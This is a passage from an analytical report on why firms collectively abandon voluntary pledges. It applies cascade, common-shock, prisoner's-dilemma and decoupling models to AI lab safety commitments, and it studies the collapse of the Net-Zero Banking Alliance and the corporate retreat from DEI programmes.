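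These results support the idea that members will keep a pledge they no longer want if each would lose enough by leaving alone. They also suggest that it would be dangerous for a large member to leave first, because its exit could push the group past a threshold that members leaving one at a time would not reach. But no participant in either experiment was larger than the others, so this second point remains an inference.

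The experiments provide more direct evidence about common knowledge. With the tipping point still at 43%, Andreoni and colleagues polled people in six societies on which colour they preferred, at a time when most should have wanted green. Five of the societies then changed. In another six, the instructions included what most people in other societies had preferred at each stage, and four changed. Participants in every version already knew the odds that others' payments would switch, so besides knowing that most people probably wanted green, they needed a reason to expect others to act on it.

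Letting participants see each other's choices immediately did not help in the same way. Only one society in six changed, and in the rest people made fewer attempts to start a change than in the ordinary version. They could see at once that nearly everybody was still choosing blue. Close monitoring might likewise stabilize a pledge while most companies comply, but speed up its collapse once they stop.

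### Thresholds that can fit any outcome

The main objection to threshold models is that thresholds can't be observed. If six labs leave a pledge in the order F, D, E, C, B, A, anyone can assign them the thresholds in the table above and conclude that a cascade took place. The same thresholds would fit if all six had left because of an election and ignored one another. Granovetter admitted that inferring thresholds from the order in which people act is "tautological". He also discussed Max Weber's example of people in a street who all open their umbrellas at once because it has started to rain. In his view, the model has in effect failed when most thresholds are 0% or 100%, because then hardly anyone's behaviour depends on anyone else's.

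Even when people do influence one another, the order in which they act is a misleading guide to their thresholds. *The Opacity Problem in Social Contagion* (Berry, Cameron and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of three friends, one of whom will act alone while each of the others needs to see one person act. Whoever goes last has seen two people act, and so seems to have a threshold of two when it is really one. In one of the paper's simulations, everyone had a threshold of 20%, but about a tenth appeared to need 100%, judging by the share of their contacts who had acted first. The researchers also followed 50 hashtags among 3.2 million Twitter users, and the true threshold was uncertain for about one adoption in five. For two hashtags in five, the conclusion about whether encouragement from peers helped the hashtag spread was reversed depending on how the researchers handled this uncertainty.

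The same problem arises with the six labs. After A's exit, B, C and E all leave with 45% of the market gone. An observer who took 45% as each lab's threshold would be right about B and badly wrong about E. The observer can infer only that each of the three was willing to stay with 15% of the market gone and unwilling to stay with 45% gone.

Researchers can answer much of the objection by measuring thresholds in advance. Lazzaro, Mariani and colleagues (2025), in *What shifts threshold distributions in social contagions?*, offered 399 people a series of gambles presented as products. Each was an urn of 40 balls, some of them hidden. Participants could take a guaranteed 100 points or draw a ball, which paid 300 points if it was blue and nothing if it was orange. For each urn, they said whether they would draw if none, one, two, three or all four of their peers had chosen to, and real money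 depended on their answers.

In 92.9% of cases the answers fitted a single threshold. Thresholds were higher when people knew less about the urn. For an attractive urn with nothing hidden, people who were willing to draw needed to see an average of 0.30 peers out of four do so first. With half the balls hidden, they needed to see 1.59. The share of people whose choice depended on their peers rose from 14.0% to 57.6%. If companies behave similarly, they will probably watch each other most closely when they are unsure how much leaving a pledge will hurt them, for instance just after a change of government.

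Measured thresholds are most convincing when they predict new data. *Integrating behavioral experimental findings into dynamical models to inform social change interventions* (2024) reports that thresholds estimated from two choice experiments accurately predicted individual choices not used in the estimates. Granovetter describes an earlier attempt by David Dozier, who had records of when women in 23 Korean villages first adopted family planning. Dozier used 18 villages to estimate how a woman's threshold depended on her circumstances, then predicted the outcome in the other five. His method did far better than ordinary statistical forecasts when those circumstances explained more than half of the variation in thresholds, but worse when they explained less. He also used some information that would not have been available in advance, so his success is less impressive than it sounds.

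An analyst who cannot survey the heads of AI labs could still rank the companies by their likely thresholds before the first exit, using their ownership, dependence on government contracts and past statements, and then check the ranking against what happens. Each further exit that a company doesn't follow raises the lowest threshold it could have. The best evidence of a cascade would come from a large company leaving for a reason that doesn't affect the others, such as a takeover. If its close rivals then left while similar companies with little connection to it stayed, a common shock would be a poor explanation. The escape clauses in frontier labs' safety frameworks make part of this work easier, because they amount to published thresholds.

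## Other reasons why companies change course together

Companies can leave a pledge one after another even if none of them ever hid its views. They may treat each exit as evidence that leaving is wise, or respond separately to the same election. Leaving may benefit each company whatever the others do. Or the pledge may have changed so little inside the companies that they lose nothing by dropping it. A list of exit dates could fit any of these explanations, so the useful predictions are those that differ between them.

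### Copying companies that may know better

In an informational cascade, actors disregard their own information and copy earlier choices, which they take as evidence. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) and *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) developed the idea independently. In both models, copying is rational for each actor, yet the group makes worse decisions than it could.

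Suppose companies decide one at a time whether to leave a pledge. Staying is the better choice, but the companies start out thinking that leaving is equally likely to be good or bad. Each company has some private information, such as a legal opinion, that favors the better choice 60% of the time. It can see what earlier companies did but not what they knew.

1. The first company follows its own information, so it wrongly leaves 40% of the time.
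2. The second company can infer what the first one knew. If its own information agrees, it does the same. If not, the two pieces of evidence cancel out and it tosses a coin.
3. Both companies therefore leave with probability 0.4 × (0.4 + 0.6 × ½) = 28%. Both stay with probability 0.6 × (0.6 + 0.4 × ½) = 48%. The other 24% of the time they split.
4. If both left, the third company leaves too, even if its own information favours staying. Its exit reveals nothing about what it knew, so the fourth company faces the same evidence and does the same, as does every company after that.
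5. If the first two split, their choices cancel out and the third company starts the process again.

The wrong cascade eventually forms with probability 0.28 ÷ (0.28 + 0.48), or about 37%. For private information of accuracy p, the general formula is

(2 − p)(1 − p) / 2(1 − p + p²).

A company that ignored everyone else would be wrong 40% of the time, so watching the others hardly helps. If 101 companies pooled their information and followed the majority, they would be wrong only about 2% of the time. In this example, a cascade has begun by the fourth decision 94% of the time, which is fast enough to matter in a small industry.

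The third company has very little confidence that leaving is right. The first exit makes the odds 3 to 2 in favour of leaving. The second exit is weaker evidence and multiplies the odds by only 8/7, because the second company may have decided by coin toss. If the third company's own information favours staying, the combined odds are 3/2 × 8/7 × 2/3 = 8/7, so it leaves while only 53% sure, and the hundredth company would be no surer. A public report in favour of staying that is right only 54% of the time would therefore be enough to make the next company with similar private information stay. Bikhchandani and colleagues prove more generally that public news weaker than one person's private information can break a cascade of any length.

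An informational cascade is easier to reverse than conformity that comes from penalties or from the benefits of doing what others do, which usually hardens as more people conform. So if companies left a pledge because of an informational cascade, some should return when credible news shows that leaving was a mistake, whereas a company that had never wanted the pledge would have no reason to return.

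One of their possible examples resembles a pledge that companies adopt and abandon together. In a New Mexico village with 84 maize growers, a hybrid seed yielded three times as much as the old one. The share of growers using it rose from zero in 1945 to 60% in 1947, then fell to 3% two years later, after the villagers decided that the new maize tasted worse. But each household could taste the maize for itself, so the growers might have given it up at the same time without paying attention to their neighbours.

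The model doesn't fit frontier labs well. It assumes that people learn from one another only by observing actions, and that nobody gains or loses directly from what the others do. Labs talk to each other and compete. Copying is more plausible on narrow questions that a lab can't settle alone, such as whether officials will punish a company for leaving. On such a question, as in the currency model, a well-informed company that moves first can lead all the others, even if it is small.

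### Reacting to the same event

A common shock is an outside event, such as an election or a court ruling, that leads many companies to change course at once without any of them influencing the others. Such shocks are hard to recognise, a difficulty the economist Charles Manski calls the reflection problem. In *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences and Life* (2006), he compares it to watching a person and their mirror image move together. Someone who knew no optics could never tell from watching whether the image causes the person's movements, reflects them, or responds with the person to something else.

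A simplified version of his mathematics shows why exit figures alone can't solve it. Let s be the share of an industry that a shock would drive out if companies ignored each other. Let b be the strength of their influence on one another, from 0 for none to just under 1. The total share that leaves, m, is then

m = s + bm, so m = s / (1 − b).

If the shock alone would drive out 60% of an industry's companies and they ignore each other, 60% leave. In a second industry, where the shock alone would drive out only 30% but b is 0.5, 60% also leave. Influence accounts for half of the exits in the second industry and none in the first.

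If a shock hits every company equally, more data of the same kind does not help separate its effect from the influence of other companies, as Manski showed in *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects* (1991). Telling them apart requires companies in the same industry that differ in their exposure to the shock. Suppose an election threatens only companies with government contracts. If the election alone explains the exits, companies with contracts will leave even while their peers stay, and companies without contracts will stay even after their peers have left. An exit by a company with no contracts and close ties to those that left would suggest influence.

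Researchers also need to know in advance who watches whom. A lab might follow its nearest rival, the cloud company that supplies its computers, or other firms that sell to the military. Manski proved that researchers can't tell from behaviour alone which group matters, or even whether any does. An analyst who chooses the group after seeing which companies left can nearly always find one that fits. He lists two other sources of evidence, which are experiments that assign people to groups at random and people's own explanations of their behaviour. Nobody can assign AI labs to industries at random, so researchers have to rely on explanations, and executives have reasons to slant those once the political mood has changed.

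The timing of exits does not reliably show whether companies copied each other or reacted separately to the same event. Boards meet on different dates, so exits caused by one election can be spread over several months, while companies that watch each other daily can copy an exit within a week.

### Leaving because it pays

In a prisoner's dilemma, each party does better by defecting whatever the others do, although all would do better if everyone cooperated than if everyone defected. Suppose two labs each earn 3 if both keep a pledge and 2 if both abandon it. If only one abandons it, that lab earns 4 and the other earns 1. Each lab therefore earns 1 more by abandoning the pledge, whether its rival keeps it (4 instead of 3) or abandons it (2 instead of 1). Both labs abandon the pledge and earn 2 each, instead of the 3 they would have earned if both had kept it.

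Nobody in this story has hidden anything or learned from anyone else. *Herd Behavior and Cascading in Capital Markets* (Hirshleifer and Teoh, 2001) similarly separates interactions through payoffs from learning and from concern for reputation.

In the simple dilemma, neither lab would have kept the pledge for even a day, so it cannot explain why a pledge lasts for a while and then collapses. One remedy is to assume that the labs face the same choice every year, and that if one leaves, the other leaves for good the year after. A lab that leaves first then gains 1 this year and loses 1 in every later year. Staying is worthwhile if a lab values next year's earnings at least half as much as this year's. The pledge can therefore last for years and then collapse without any change in the labs' goals, for instance if they come to believe that whoever leads in the next twelve months will win the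 whole market.

In this repeated version, labs leave after a rival leaves, as they do in a threshold cascade, so the order of exits doesn't distinguish a dilemma from a cascade. Labs' attitudes to regulation are better evidence. A lab caught in a dilemma would welcome a law that held all its rivals to the pledge, because it would then earn 3 instead of 2. A lab that had only pretended to want the pledge would oppose the law, at least in private. Public support for the law isn't conclusive, though, because a lab can safely praise a law that it expects never to pass.

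### Pledges that never changed practice

Decoupling means adopting a policy in public while leaving practice largely unchanged. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argued that organisations adopt many of their formal policies because society regards them as proper, whether or not they help with the work. When the policy and the work conflict, the organisation keeps both and lets them diverge by setting vague goals and avoiding inspection. Outsiders often cooperate by accepting the paperwork at face value.

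Meyer and Rowan expected organisations in the same industry to look alike on paper and differ in practice. They did not regard this as fraud, since staff may sincerely try to make things work behind the formal policy. Similarly, companies that accepted nearly the same text in the White House commitments on AI differed widely in how much of it outsiders could verify.

Share buybacks provide better measurements, because anyone with the accounts can compare the number of shares a company planned to buy with the number it bought. *Decoupling Policy from Practice* (Westphal and Zajac, 2001) followed large American companies over six years in the late 1980s and early 1990s, when investors were pressing managers to show that they served shareholders. On average, the companies had left 57% of the shares in their earlier programmes unbought. They carried out less of a new programme if the chief executive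 had more power over the board. They also did less if they shared directors with companies that had neglected their buyback programmes, which suggests that boards learn from each other how little they need to do.

These are correlations, though Westphal and Zajac controlled for cash flow, debt, size and several other differences between the companies. A company may also leave a buyback unfinished for an innocent reason, such as finding a better use for the money. The finance professor David Ikenberry found that companies rarely announced programmes they never meant to carry out, according to the University of Illinois News Bureau's *Study: Some stock repurchase plans just empty promises*. Companies' conduct on executive pay is harder to excuse. Westphal and Zajac report that companies never granted any shares under 54% of the long-term incentive plans they adopted, supposedly to tie pay to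 performance.

Policies can have effects even when companies don't carry them out. Westphal and Zajac (1998), in *Symbolic Management of Stockholders*, studied more than 400 corporations over ten years and found that share prices could rise when a company announced an incentive plan, even if it never used the plan. Adopting a plan also made more serious reforms less likely. A safety pledge might likewise reduce pressure for a law without making any model safer.

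Disclosure seems to narrow the gap between the buybacks companies announce and those they complete. From January 2004, the US Securities and Exchange Commission required companies to report each quarter how many shares they had bought back. *The Effect of Enhanced Disclosure on Open Market Stock Repurchases* (2007) tracked the 365 programmes announced that year and found that companies were more likely to complete them than earlier programmes. Other things may also have changed in 2004, so the rule may not explain the whole increase.

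If a pledge was decoupled from practice, a company's practice should look the same before it joins, while it belongs and after it leaves. The comparison has to start before the company joins, because a company that improved its practice on joining and kept the improvement after leaving would also show no change at the exit. That company would have stopped talking about a policy it still followed.

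### Joining to look legitimate

Decoupling does not explain why so many companies adopt the same policy. *The iron cage revisited institutional isomorphism and collective rationality in organizational fields* (DiMaggio and Powell, 2000; first published in 1983) describes three processes that make organisations alike. Coercive pressure comes from those an organisation depends on, above all the state. Mimetic pressure leads organisations to copy others when they are unsure what to do. Normative pressure comes from professions whose members learn the same standards and carry them from one employer to the next.

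All three could have drawn companies into AI safety pledges. The White House asked for them, Anthropic had published a framework that others could copy, and safety researchers move between labs. *Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling*, a review of this research, cautions that similarity is a possible result of a policy's spread and that many researchers have mistaken it for the cause. The tendency of companies in one industry to be alike therefore doesn't explain why labs adopted frameworks.

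Imitation for legitimacy resembles an informational cascade, in which a company copies a policy because others may know that it works. But a company seeking legitimacy copies the policy to look responsible, so evidence that the policy doesn't work may not change its decision. The theory is less useful for explaining why companies abandon policies together. It can explain this if the people who confer legitimacy change their demands, for example after a new government takes office, but that explanation is hard to distinguish from a common shock.

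### Tests for the cases that follow

| Explanation | Order and spacing of exits | What exits follow | Private and public statements | Practice after exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference falsification with a threshold cascade | In sequence, often speeding up | Peers' exits | Private doubts date from before the exit | Falls if the company disliked the pledge |
| Informational cascade | In sequence, after a company that seems well informed | Peers' exits, with returns after contrary news | They agree, though the company has set aside its own evidence | Changes with the policy |
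| Common shock | Most exposed companies first, often close together | The outside event, even if peers stay | They agree, and both change after the event | Changes if the event altered costs |
| Prisoner's dilemma | At once, or soon after a rival's exit | A rival's exit or a bigger prize for leaving | They agree that the company would stay if all had to | Weakens |
| Decoupling | No particular order | Whatever makes the pledge inconvenient | Private indifference throughout | Same as before joining |

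More than one of these explanations can apply to the same case. An election might make it easier for companies that had always disliked a pledge to leave it, and their exits might then persuade others to follow. A case that passes one test for a common shock could therefore still contain a cascade.

The small number of labs is a harder problem. Suppose three of six labs hold large government contracts, and an analyst predicts that those three will leave first. Even if they do, a random order would produce the same result one time in 20. With two such labs out of five, the chance is one in ten. An analyst who tries several ways of dividing the labs will probably find one that fits by chance. The companies' decisions may also depend on each other, so six exits can provide much less evidence than six independent decisions would.

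Manski recommends starting with what the data alone show, then adding assumptions one at a time, because stronger assumptions make a conclusion less credible. This often gives a range instead of a single answer. If ten companies leave a pledge, four of them before an election, the election can explain at most six of the exits, unless those four expected the result.

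## Commitments that cost little to leave: the Net-Zero Banking Alliance

The Net-Zero Banking Alliance lasted about four and a half years. At its height, its members held two-fifths of the world's banking assets, and it closed ten months after the first large American bank left. The case is a better test of the rival explanations than most AI pledges are, because the alliance had over a hundred members, American politics affected some of them much more than others, and European regulators hold detailed records of what many of them lent.

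### What the members promised

The UN Environment Programme's finance initiative (UNEP FI) launched the alliance with 43 banks on 21 April 2021, according to its *43 banks launch net zero banking alliance*. By October 2024 it had 144 banks in 44 countries. They held $74 trillion, or 41% of global banking assets, according to research cited in Sustainability Online's *Withdrawal of banks from climate alliances risks eroding public trust*.

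In the statement that every member signed, the Net-Zero Banking Alliance (2021) committed banks to bring the greenhouse gas emissions from their lending and investments to net zero by 2050, consistent with at most 1.5°C of global warming. Most of a bank's emissions in this sense come from its borrowers, such as power companies and airlines. A bank also had to:

- set targets for 2030 or earlier in at least one high-emitting sector within 18 months of joining
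- set targets in all or most high-emitting sectors within 36 months
- publish its progress every year.

*Business as Usual* (Sastry, Verner and Marques-Ibanez, 2024) calls the alliance one of the strictest climate initiatives for banks, partly because an outside body had to check each bank's targets within four years.

Enforcement was much weaker under the Net-Zero Banking Alliance's *Governance arrangements* (2023). The secretariat read the banks' public reports and discussed any shortcomings with them. A steering group of twelve banks and a UN representative could then make a bank inactive for up to six months or remove it, but the rules included no fines. A bank could leave with a week's notice, after which the alliance took its name off a public list. Members had also signed "with the expectation that governments will follow through" on their own climate promises, so a bank could argue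 that a hostile government had changed the terms.

### Ten months of exits

Goldman Sachs left first, a month after Donald Trump won the presidential election, according to Reuters' *Wall Street banks' exodus from climate alliance sparks anger* (2025). Wells Fargo followed two weeks later without giving a reason, as Bloomberg's *Wells Fargo Says It's Quitting Climate-Banking Group* (2024) reported. By 7 January all six of the largest American banks had gone.

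| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 December 2024 | Goldman Sachs leaves |
| 20 December 2024 | Wells Fargo leaves |
| End of December 2024 | Citigroup and Bank of America leave |
| 2 January 2025 | Morgan Stanley leaves |
| 7 January 2025 | JPMorgan Chase leaves |
| January 2025 | Four large Canadian banks leave |
| Early 2025 | Macquarie of Australia and several Japanese lenders leave |
| April 2025 | The alliance loosens its 1.5°C rule |
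| July 2025 | HSBC leaves |
| August 2025 | Barclays leaves, and UBS of Switzerland soon afterwards |
| Late August 2025 | The alliance pauses its work and asks members to vote on its future |
| 3 October 2025 | The alliance closes |

The first banks to leave were few but large. By March 2025 the alliance had 134 members with $54 trillion in assets, according to the Sierra Club's *US Banks Quit Climate Alliances and Targets*. It had lost 7% of its members and 27% of its assets since October 2024.

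Most of the American banks did not explain why they left. Macquarie said that the alliance had helped it draw up its climate plans and that it no longer needed to belong. HSBC gave nearly identical reasons, according to InvestorDaily's *Is political pressure driving major banks to abandon net zero coalitions*. Barclays said that, with most global banks gone, the alliance "no longer has the membership to support our transition", in a statement quoted in AFP's *UN-backed climate banking alliance ceases operations* (2025).

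### Antitrust threats

Republican politicians had been threatening climate alliances for about two years before the election. Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to limit supply, and state attorneys general argued that financial companies had made such an agreement by jointly promising to cut emissions from coal and oil. The same argument might apply to AI labs that agreed to slow down.

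The campaign had early successes among asset managers. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Big Banks and Asset Managers Abandon the Goal of Net Zero Carbon* (2025) recounts that Vanguard left the Net Zero Asset Managers initiative in late 2022, a week after Republican attorneys general had used its membership against it in a regulatory case. A Republican-led House committee later called the climate groups a "cartel". In November 2024, eleven states sued BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, alleging that they had used such groups to restrict the supply of coal. The committee then demanded information from the initiative's American members. BlackRock left in January 2025, shortly before the deadline to reply, and told clients that membership had brought legal inquiries from public officials. On 13 January the initiative suspended its activities.

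Banks faced similar pressure from the Texas attorney general, who was reviewing four of the six large American banks for allegedly violating a state law against boycotting the oil and gas industry. Hours after JPMorgan left the alliance, his office announced that it would close all four reviews, according to GTR's *Six big US banks pull out of Net Zero Banking Alliance*.

Insurers had a third alliance, which lost its large members in 2023. Trump's victory in 2024 came too late to explain those exits or Vanguard's, but the legal threats had already begun. *Net-Zero Banking Alliance Folds After Mass Exodus by Members* (Jessop, 2025) reports that the insurers' alliance gave up its original form in 2024 and that the asset managers' initiative was still considering its future when the banks' alliance closed. In 2026, all that remains of the banks' alliance is its published guidance on setting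 targets.

### Election or cascade

The order in which banks left fits a common shock well. The large American banks, which had the most to fear from Washington and Republican states, left first. Canadian banks, some of which have large American businesses, came next. ABN AMRO's *What does the NZBA exodus tell us about banks' climate ambitions?* argues that the main cause was the change in American policy, which was expected to make oil and gas projects more profitable and clean energy less so. Three small American members, Amalgamated Bank, Areti Bank and Climate First Bank, stayed under the same new president. They were less tempting targets for an attorney general, though they may also have cared more about the pledge.

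The banks' doubts predated the election. In 2022 several American members, including JPMorgan and Bank of America, threatened to leave over stricter enforcement, according to a Bloomberg report that GTR cites. Preference falsification predicts such early reluctance, but the banks were resisting tougher terms and may have sincerely wanted the original ones. Allison Fajans-Turner of the Rainforest Action Network, a campaign group, told Mongabay that banks around the world were "getting cold feet" as the time came to produce detailed plans.

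A bank that left the alliance in 2022 would have left alone, under a president who supported the alliance's aims. A bank leaving in December 2024 could expect other banks to leave too and the incoming government to approve. The election therefore probably reduced the drawbacks of leaving as well as adding to those of staying.

The evidence that the American banks influenced one another is weaker. Their exits did speed up, with the second coming two weeks after the first and the other four within the next 18 days. But all six had a reason to leave before Trump took office on 20 January, so their exits might have clustered even if the banks had ignored each other. JPMorgan, the largest, left last, so the others did not follow it out the way the small traders follow the large one in the currency model. If there was a cascade, it looked more like Granovetter's chain, with each exit making the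 next one less conspicuous.

The later exits seem more promising as evidence that banks influenced one another, because the British, Swiss and Japanese governments were not putting the same pressure on their banks. But HSBC, Barclays and UBS do business in the United States, so American officials could still cause them trouble. Barclays came close to stating a threshold for leaving when it cited the departure of other global banks, but that would also have been a convenient explanation for a bank that was really protecting its American business.

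Share prices provide some evidence that exits made staying in the alliance less attractive, as a cascade would require. Hartanto and colleagues studied 102 listed banks between December 2024 and August 2025. On average, leaving had no reliable effect on a bank's own share price, but on several exit dates the remaining members' shares did worse than expected. Hartanto and colleagues infer that investors came to see membership as a burden once the alliance began to lose credibility. However, a new legal threat could have both prompted one bank to leave and hurt the others' shares.

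Most members never left, and the alliance still had more than 120 in mid-September 2025 (Samriddhi, 2025, *Dropouts*). Any cascade therefore ran mainly through the large international banks. These banks are the most likely to watch each other, but they also have the most to lose in America, so a list of who left can't show which factor explains the departures.

### What the pledge did to lending

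Decoupling is easier to test because regulators record what banks lend. Sastry and colleagues studied 331 banking groups in the euro area, 34 of which had joined the alliance. Members had average assets of €446 billion, compared with about €30 billion for the rest. Before the alliance began, members made 1.39% of their worldwide loans to mining, which in these data includes coal, oil and gas extraction, compared with 0.47% at other banks.

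A bank's lending to oil companies might fall after it joins the alliance because oil companies want fewer loans. To account for this, Sastry and colleagues made three comparisons at once: before and after joining, between sectors the bank had targeted and other sectors, and between members and non-members. If a member's lending to its targeted sectors grows three percentage points more slowly than its other lending after it joins, but the same gap opens at banks that never joined, the pledge probably did not cause the gap. In the strictest version, they compared members' and non-members' loans to the same firm.

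They found no sign that members had withdrawn from polluting industries. With 95% confidence, the results rule out a cut of more than 2.7% in lending to targeted sectors, or of more than 4% in worldwide lending to mining. Compared with other banks, members became about three percentage points more likely to take on a new borrower in a sector they had targeted. Members also did not seem to persuade their existing borrowers to change. Firms that borrowed mainly from members were no more likely to set climate targets, and their measured emissions did not fall significantly more than those of other firms.

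In a version of the paper for the European Central Bank, Sastry and colleagues report that members reduced credit to the sectors they had targeted, but by no more than banks without a pledge. In *Industrial Composition of Syndicated Loans and Banks' Climate Commitments*, Hale, Meisenbacher and colleagues (2026) found that 59 of the world's largest lenders moved away from high-emission industries between 2015 and 2022, whether or not they had made a climate commitment. They mainly tested other, mostly older pledges, so their study is stronger evidence about climate pledges in general than about this alliance.

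Members benefited from joining, as their environmental ratings rose by an average of 0.77 points on a ten-point scale. This is close to what Meyer and Rowan would expect, since the banks gained approval for a policy that left their main business unchanged.

The lending study ends in 2023, about two years after most members joined, so it could not show cuts that banks planned to make closer to 2030. It also includes no US-based banks. Yildirim and Vanwalleghem (2026), in *The rise and demise of the Net-Zero Banking Alliance*, found that the founding members' shares fell by about 2% when they joined, which suggests that investors at first expected the pledge to cost the banks money. Later signings and exits had no significant effect on share prices.

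BlackRock played down its own pledge, telling clients that membership "didn't impact the way we managed client portfolios". It had a strong reason to say so, because it was defending itself against a lawsuit that accused it of using such groups to restrict coal production. The statement may therefore not be the admission of decoupling that it sounds like.

### Whether the banks kept their own targets

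The six American banks all still had their own targets for 2030 and 2050 when they left. Wells Fargo abandoned its targets on 28 February 2025, ten weeks after its exit. The other five still had theirs in March, according to the Sierra Club.

Elsewhere, banks more often weakened their policies than cancelled them. *State of the Banking Transition 2025* (Brochard, Diaz Puerto et al., 2025) compared 26 large banks' scores on detailed climate criteria with the previous year's and found that 95% had not changed. Some banks had replaced firm language with vaguer wording or added exceptions to their fossil fuel policies. The banks met only 18% of the criteria, so they had few commitments to withdraw.

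The TPI Centre's *State of the Banking Transition 2026* (2026) reports that the banks it assesses have reduced their ambition overall in the past three years, and that some have cancelled commitments outright. None of the banks it followed throughout that time set a new 2030 target in 2026, though most already had such targets for the main sectors and 2030 was only four years away. These figures don't compare banks that left the alliance with banks that stayed, so they don't show that leaving caused the decline in ambition.

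Individual targets have nevertheless lasted better than the alliance. Net Zero Tracker's *Net Zero Stocktake 2026* (2026) found that 92% of 4,062 governments and companies kept the same or a similar target status over the past year. The antitrust threats may be part of the reason, since a company that sets a target by itself has made no agreement with its competitors.

### Weakening the rules to save the alliance

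The alliance repeatedly tried to keep its large members by asking less of them. After the threats of 2022, it assured banks that it would add no new requirements, and the Americans stayed for another two years. The alliance adjusted its rules for large banks again in 2024, Reuters reports. In April 2025, with the Americans gone, the remaining members voted to relax the temperature rule, according to Sustainable Investor's *Banking on climate action*. Instead of 1.5°C, banks could now aim for "well below" 2°C, the upper limit in the Paris climate agreement. AFP saw internal documents that changed requirements to recommendations.

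This last concession helped drive out Triodos, a Dutch bank that favours withdrawing money from polluting companies, according to portfolio institutional's *NZBA calls it a day with the end of operations* (2025). It did not keep HSBC, Barclays or UBS, which all left within about four months. Weaker rules can keep a member that objects to the rules, as they seem to have done in 2022, but they do much less to keep a bank that fears being sued for belonging to the group. A committed bank like Triodos values membership partly because it sets the bank apart from less demanding competitors, and looser rules reduce that value.

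European banks had complained that American members were blocking stronger rules, according to Patrick McCully of the campaign group Reclaim Finance. He said in January 2025 that they could now prove they meant it. Three months later the alliance voted to weaken its rules instead. European banks made up 80 of its 142 members in January. Each member had one vote, and under the 2023 rules a change needed two-thirds of the votes cast, so the Europeans could have blocked it together. Some may have blamed the Americans while privately opposing stronger rules themselves, which would be preference falsification among banks that had not left. Others may have preferred strict rules but thought only looser ones could save the alliance.

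The vote to close may not have reflected what most members wanted. If the 2023 rules still applied, only half the members had to vote and two-thirds of those had to agree, so a third of the membership could have ended the alliance. In January, Standard Chartered, ING and Deutsche Bank had said they would stay, according to MPA's *Major US banks exit net-zero alliance*. Unless they changed their minds, the alliance ended against their wishes.

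Most likely, legal threats and the election gave reluctant American banks a reason to leave, and their exit then made membership less useful to other large banks. This account partly supports the idea that a few powerful companies can bring down a pledge that others would have kept. The members lost a common standard and a shared duty to report progress, but the lending records provide little evidence that the alliance had been limiting loans to fossil fuel companies.

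## Retreat in public, continuity in practice: corporate diversity programmes

Unlike the banks' climate alliance, diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programmes in American companies had no membership list. Each company chose its own mix of hiring goals, training, mentoring and staff networks, and it could drop the name and keep the programme, or the reverse. That makes it possible to compare what companies wrote with what they did.

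### From George Floyd's murder to the first exits

After a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd in May 2020, large companies pledged tens of billions of dollars to racial justice. The law professors Fairfax and Martinez (2026) recount in *The Miscalculation of Corporate DEI Risk* that many boards also began to oversee diversity themselves. McDonald's, Nike and Starbucks tied part of senior executives' pay to the share of women and minorities in leadership. Employees, investors and customers were pressing for such steps, so even companies that disliked the steps had reasons to take them.

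In June 2023 the Supreme Court stopped universities from considering race in admissions. By October, Netflix, Disney and Warner Bros. Discovery had parted with senior diversity executives, as Umoh (2023) reported. Yet the ruling did not cover employers, and the law already barred them from using race in hiring.

Many companies reacted anyway. Adina Sterling and Jennifer Dudley of Columbia Business School surveyed 505 human resources professionals in June and July 2024. Just over half knew of the ruling, and of those, half wrongly believed that it applied to workplaces and another 21% weren't sure. Of all respondents, 62% said their companies had changed at least one hiring practice in response to the ruling or in anticipation of it. Some who understood the ruling also reported changes. Sterling and Dudley suggest that these companies feared becoming a target, copied their peers, or had never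 much liked the programmes and now had an excuse. The survey can't separate these motives, but it shows that the retreat began before the presidential election.

The public retreat from diversity programmes began in mid-2024 with Tractor Supply, a chain of farm-goods shops, followed by John Deere, Ford and, in November, Walmart. Meta and McDonald's announced theirs in January 2025, shortly before Donald Trump took office, and Target and Google followed within about two weeks of his inauguration. By then Trump had signed orders against diversity programmes in the government and among its contractors. Two months after Citigroup's head of talent called diversity "part of our DNA", the bank ended its diversity goals and cited one of the orders, according to Bloomberg's *Citi Diversity U-Turn Signals Wall Street's Retreat Under Trump* (2025).

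Walmart, by far the largest of the 2024 group, left only after several others had, which resembles the cascade in Granovetter's riot example. But activists such as Robby Starbuck were publicly attacking individual companies' policies, so the order of exits may partly reflect which companies they chose to target.

### How far the words had ever matched the hiring

The best evidence on companies' diversity practices predates their public retreat. Larcker, McClure and colleagues (2025), in *The Limited Corporate Response to DEI Controversies*, collected 1,293 news reports of race or sex discrimination at 315 American companies between 2008 and 2022. They used online career profiles to estimate what share of each company's new hires were women or non-white. To isolate the effect of a controversy, they compared hiring in the year it broke and the next three years with hiring in other years at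 the same company, adjusting for industry trends.

After a controversy, the share of new hires who were women or non-white rose by 0.48 percentage points from an average of about 59%, or roughly one extra hire in 200. The increase was almost entirely in junior and peripheral jobs, and the share fell among senior managers. More women and non-white employees also left, which offset much of the gain.

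Companies' public statements changed far more. They discussed diversity 17.6% more in the documents they send shareholders before annual votes, 16.1% more in social responsibility reports and 11.5% more on Twitter. The companies that increased this discussion most did not hire differently from the rest. Larcker and colleagues caution that the results are descriptive because controversies don't affect companies at random. Hiring is also only one part of a diversity programme. Still, because saying more about diversity was barely associated with changes in hiring, there is little reason to expect hiring to change when companies say less.

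Wells Fargo is an extreme case. After a public outcry over its chief executive's remarks, the bank required managers to interview diverse candidates for well-paid jobs. Shareholders later sued, alleging that the bank had held sham interviews to appear compliant, and the bank settled.

### What companies deleted

The retreat in language is visible in the annual reports (Form 10-K) that American public companies must file with the securities regulator. *DEI in Transition* (Tonello, 2025) presents a review of these reports by the Conference Board, a business research group. Of the 100 largest companies, 53% had materially changed how they presented diversity since the year before. A third had deleted the word "equity" entirely, but only 11% had done the same with the acronym "DEI". Substantial changes were more common among technology companies (78%) than health care companies (31%).

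The deletions continued in 2026. The law firm Orrick compared the 2024 reports of S&P 500 companies with those that 417 of them filed in the first three months of 2026 (Delikat, Goldsmith and Goudy, 2026, *Evolving Legal and Regulatory Dynamics for DEI Challenges*). The share using "DEI" or a similar term fell from 90% to 8%, and the share disclosing anything about diversity fell from 97% to 55%. Three-quarters of the companies that still wrote about the subject used the word "inclusion".

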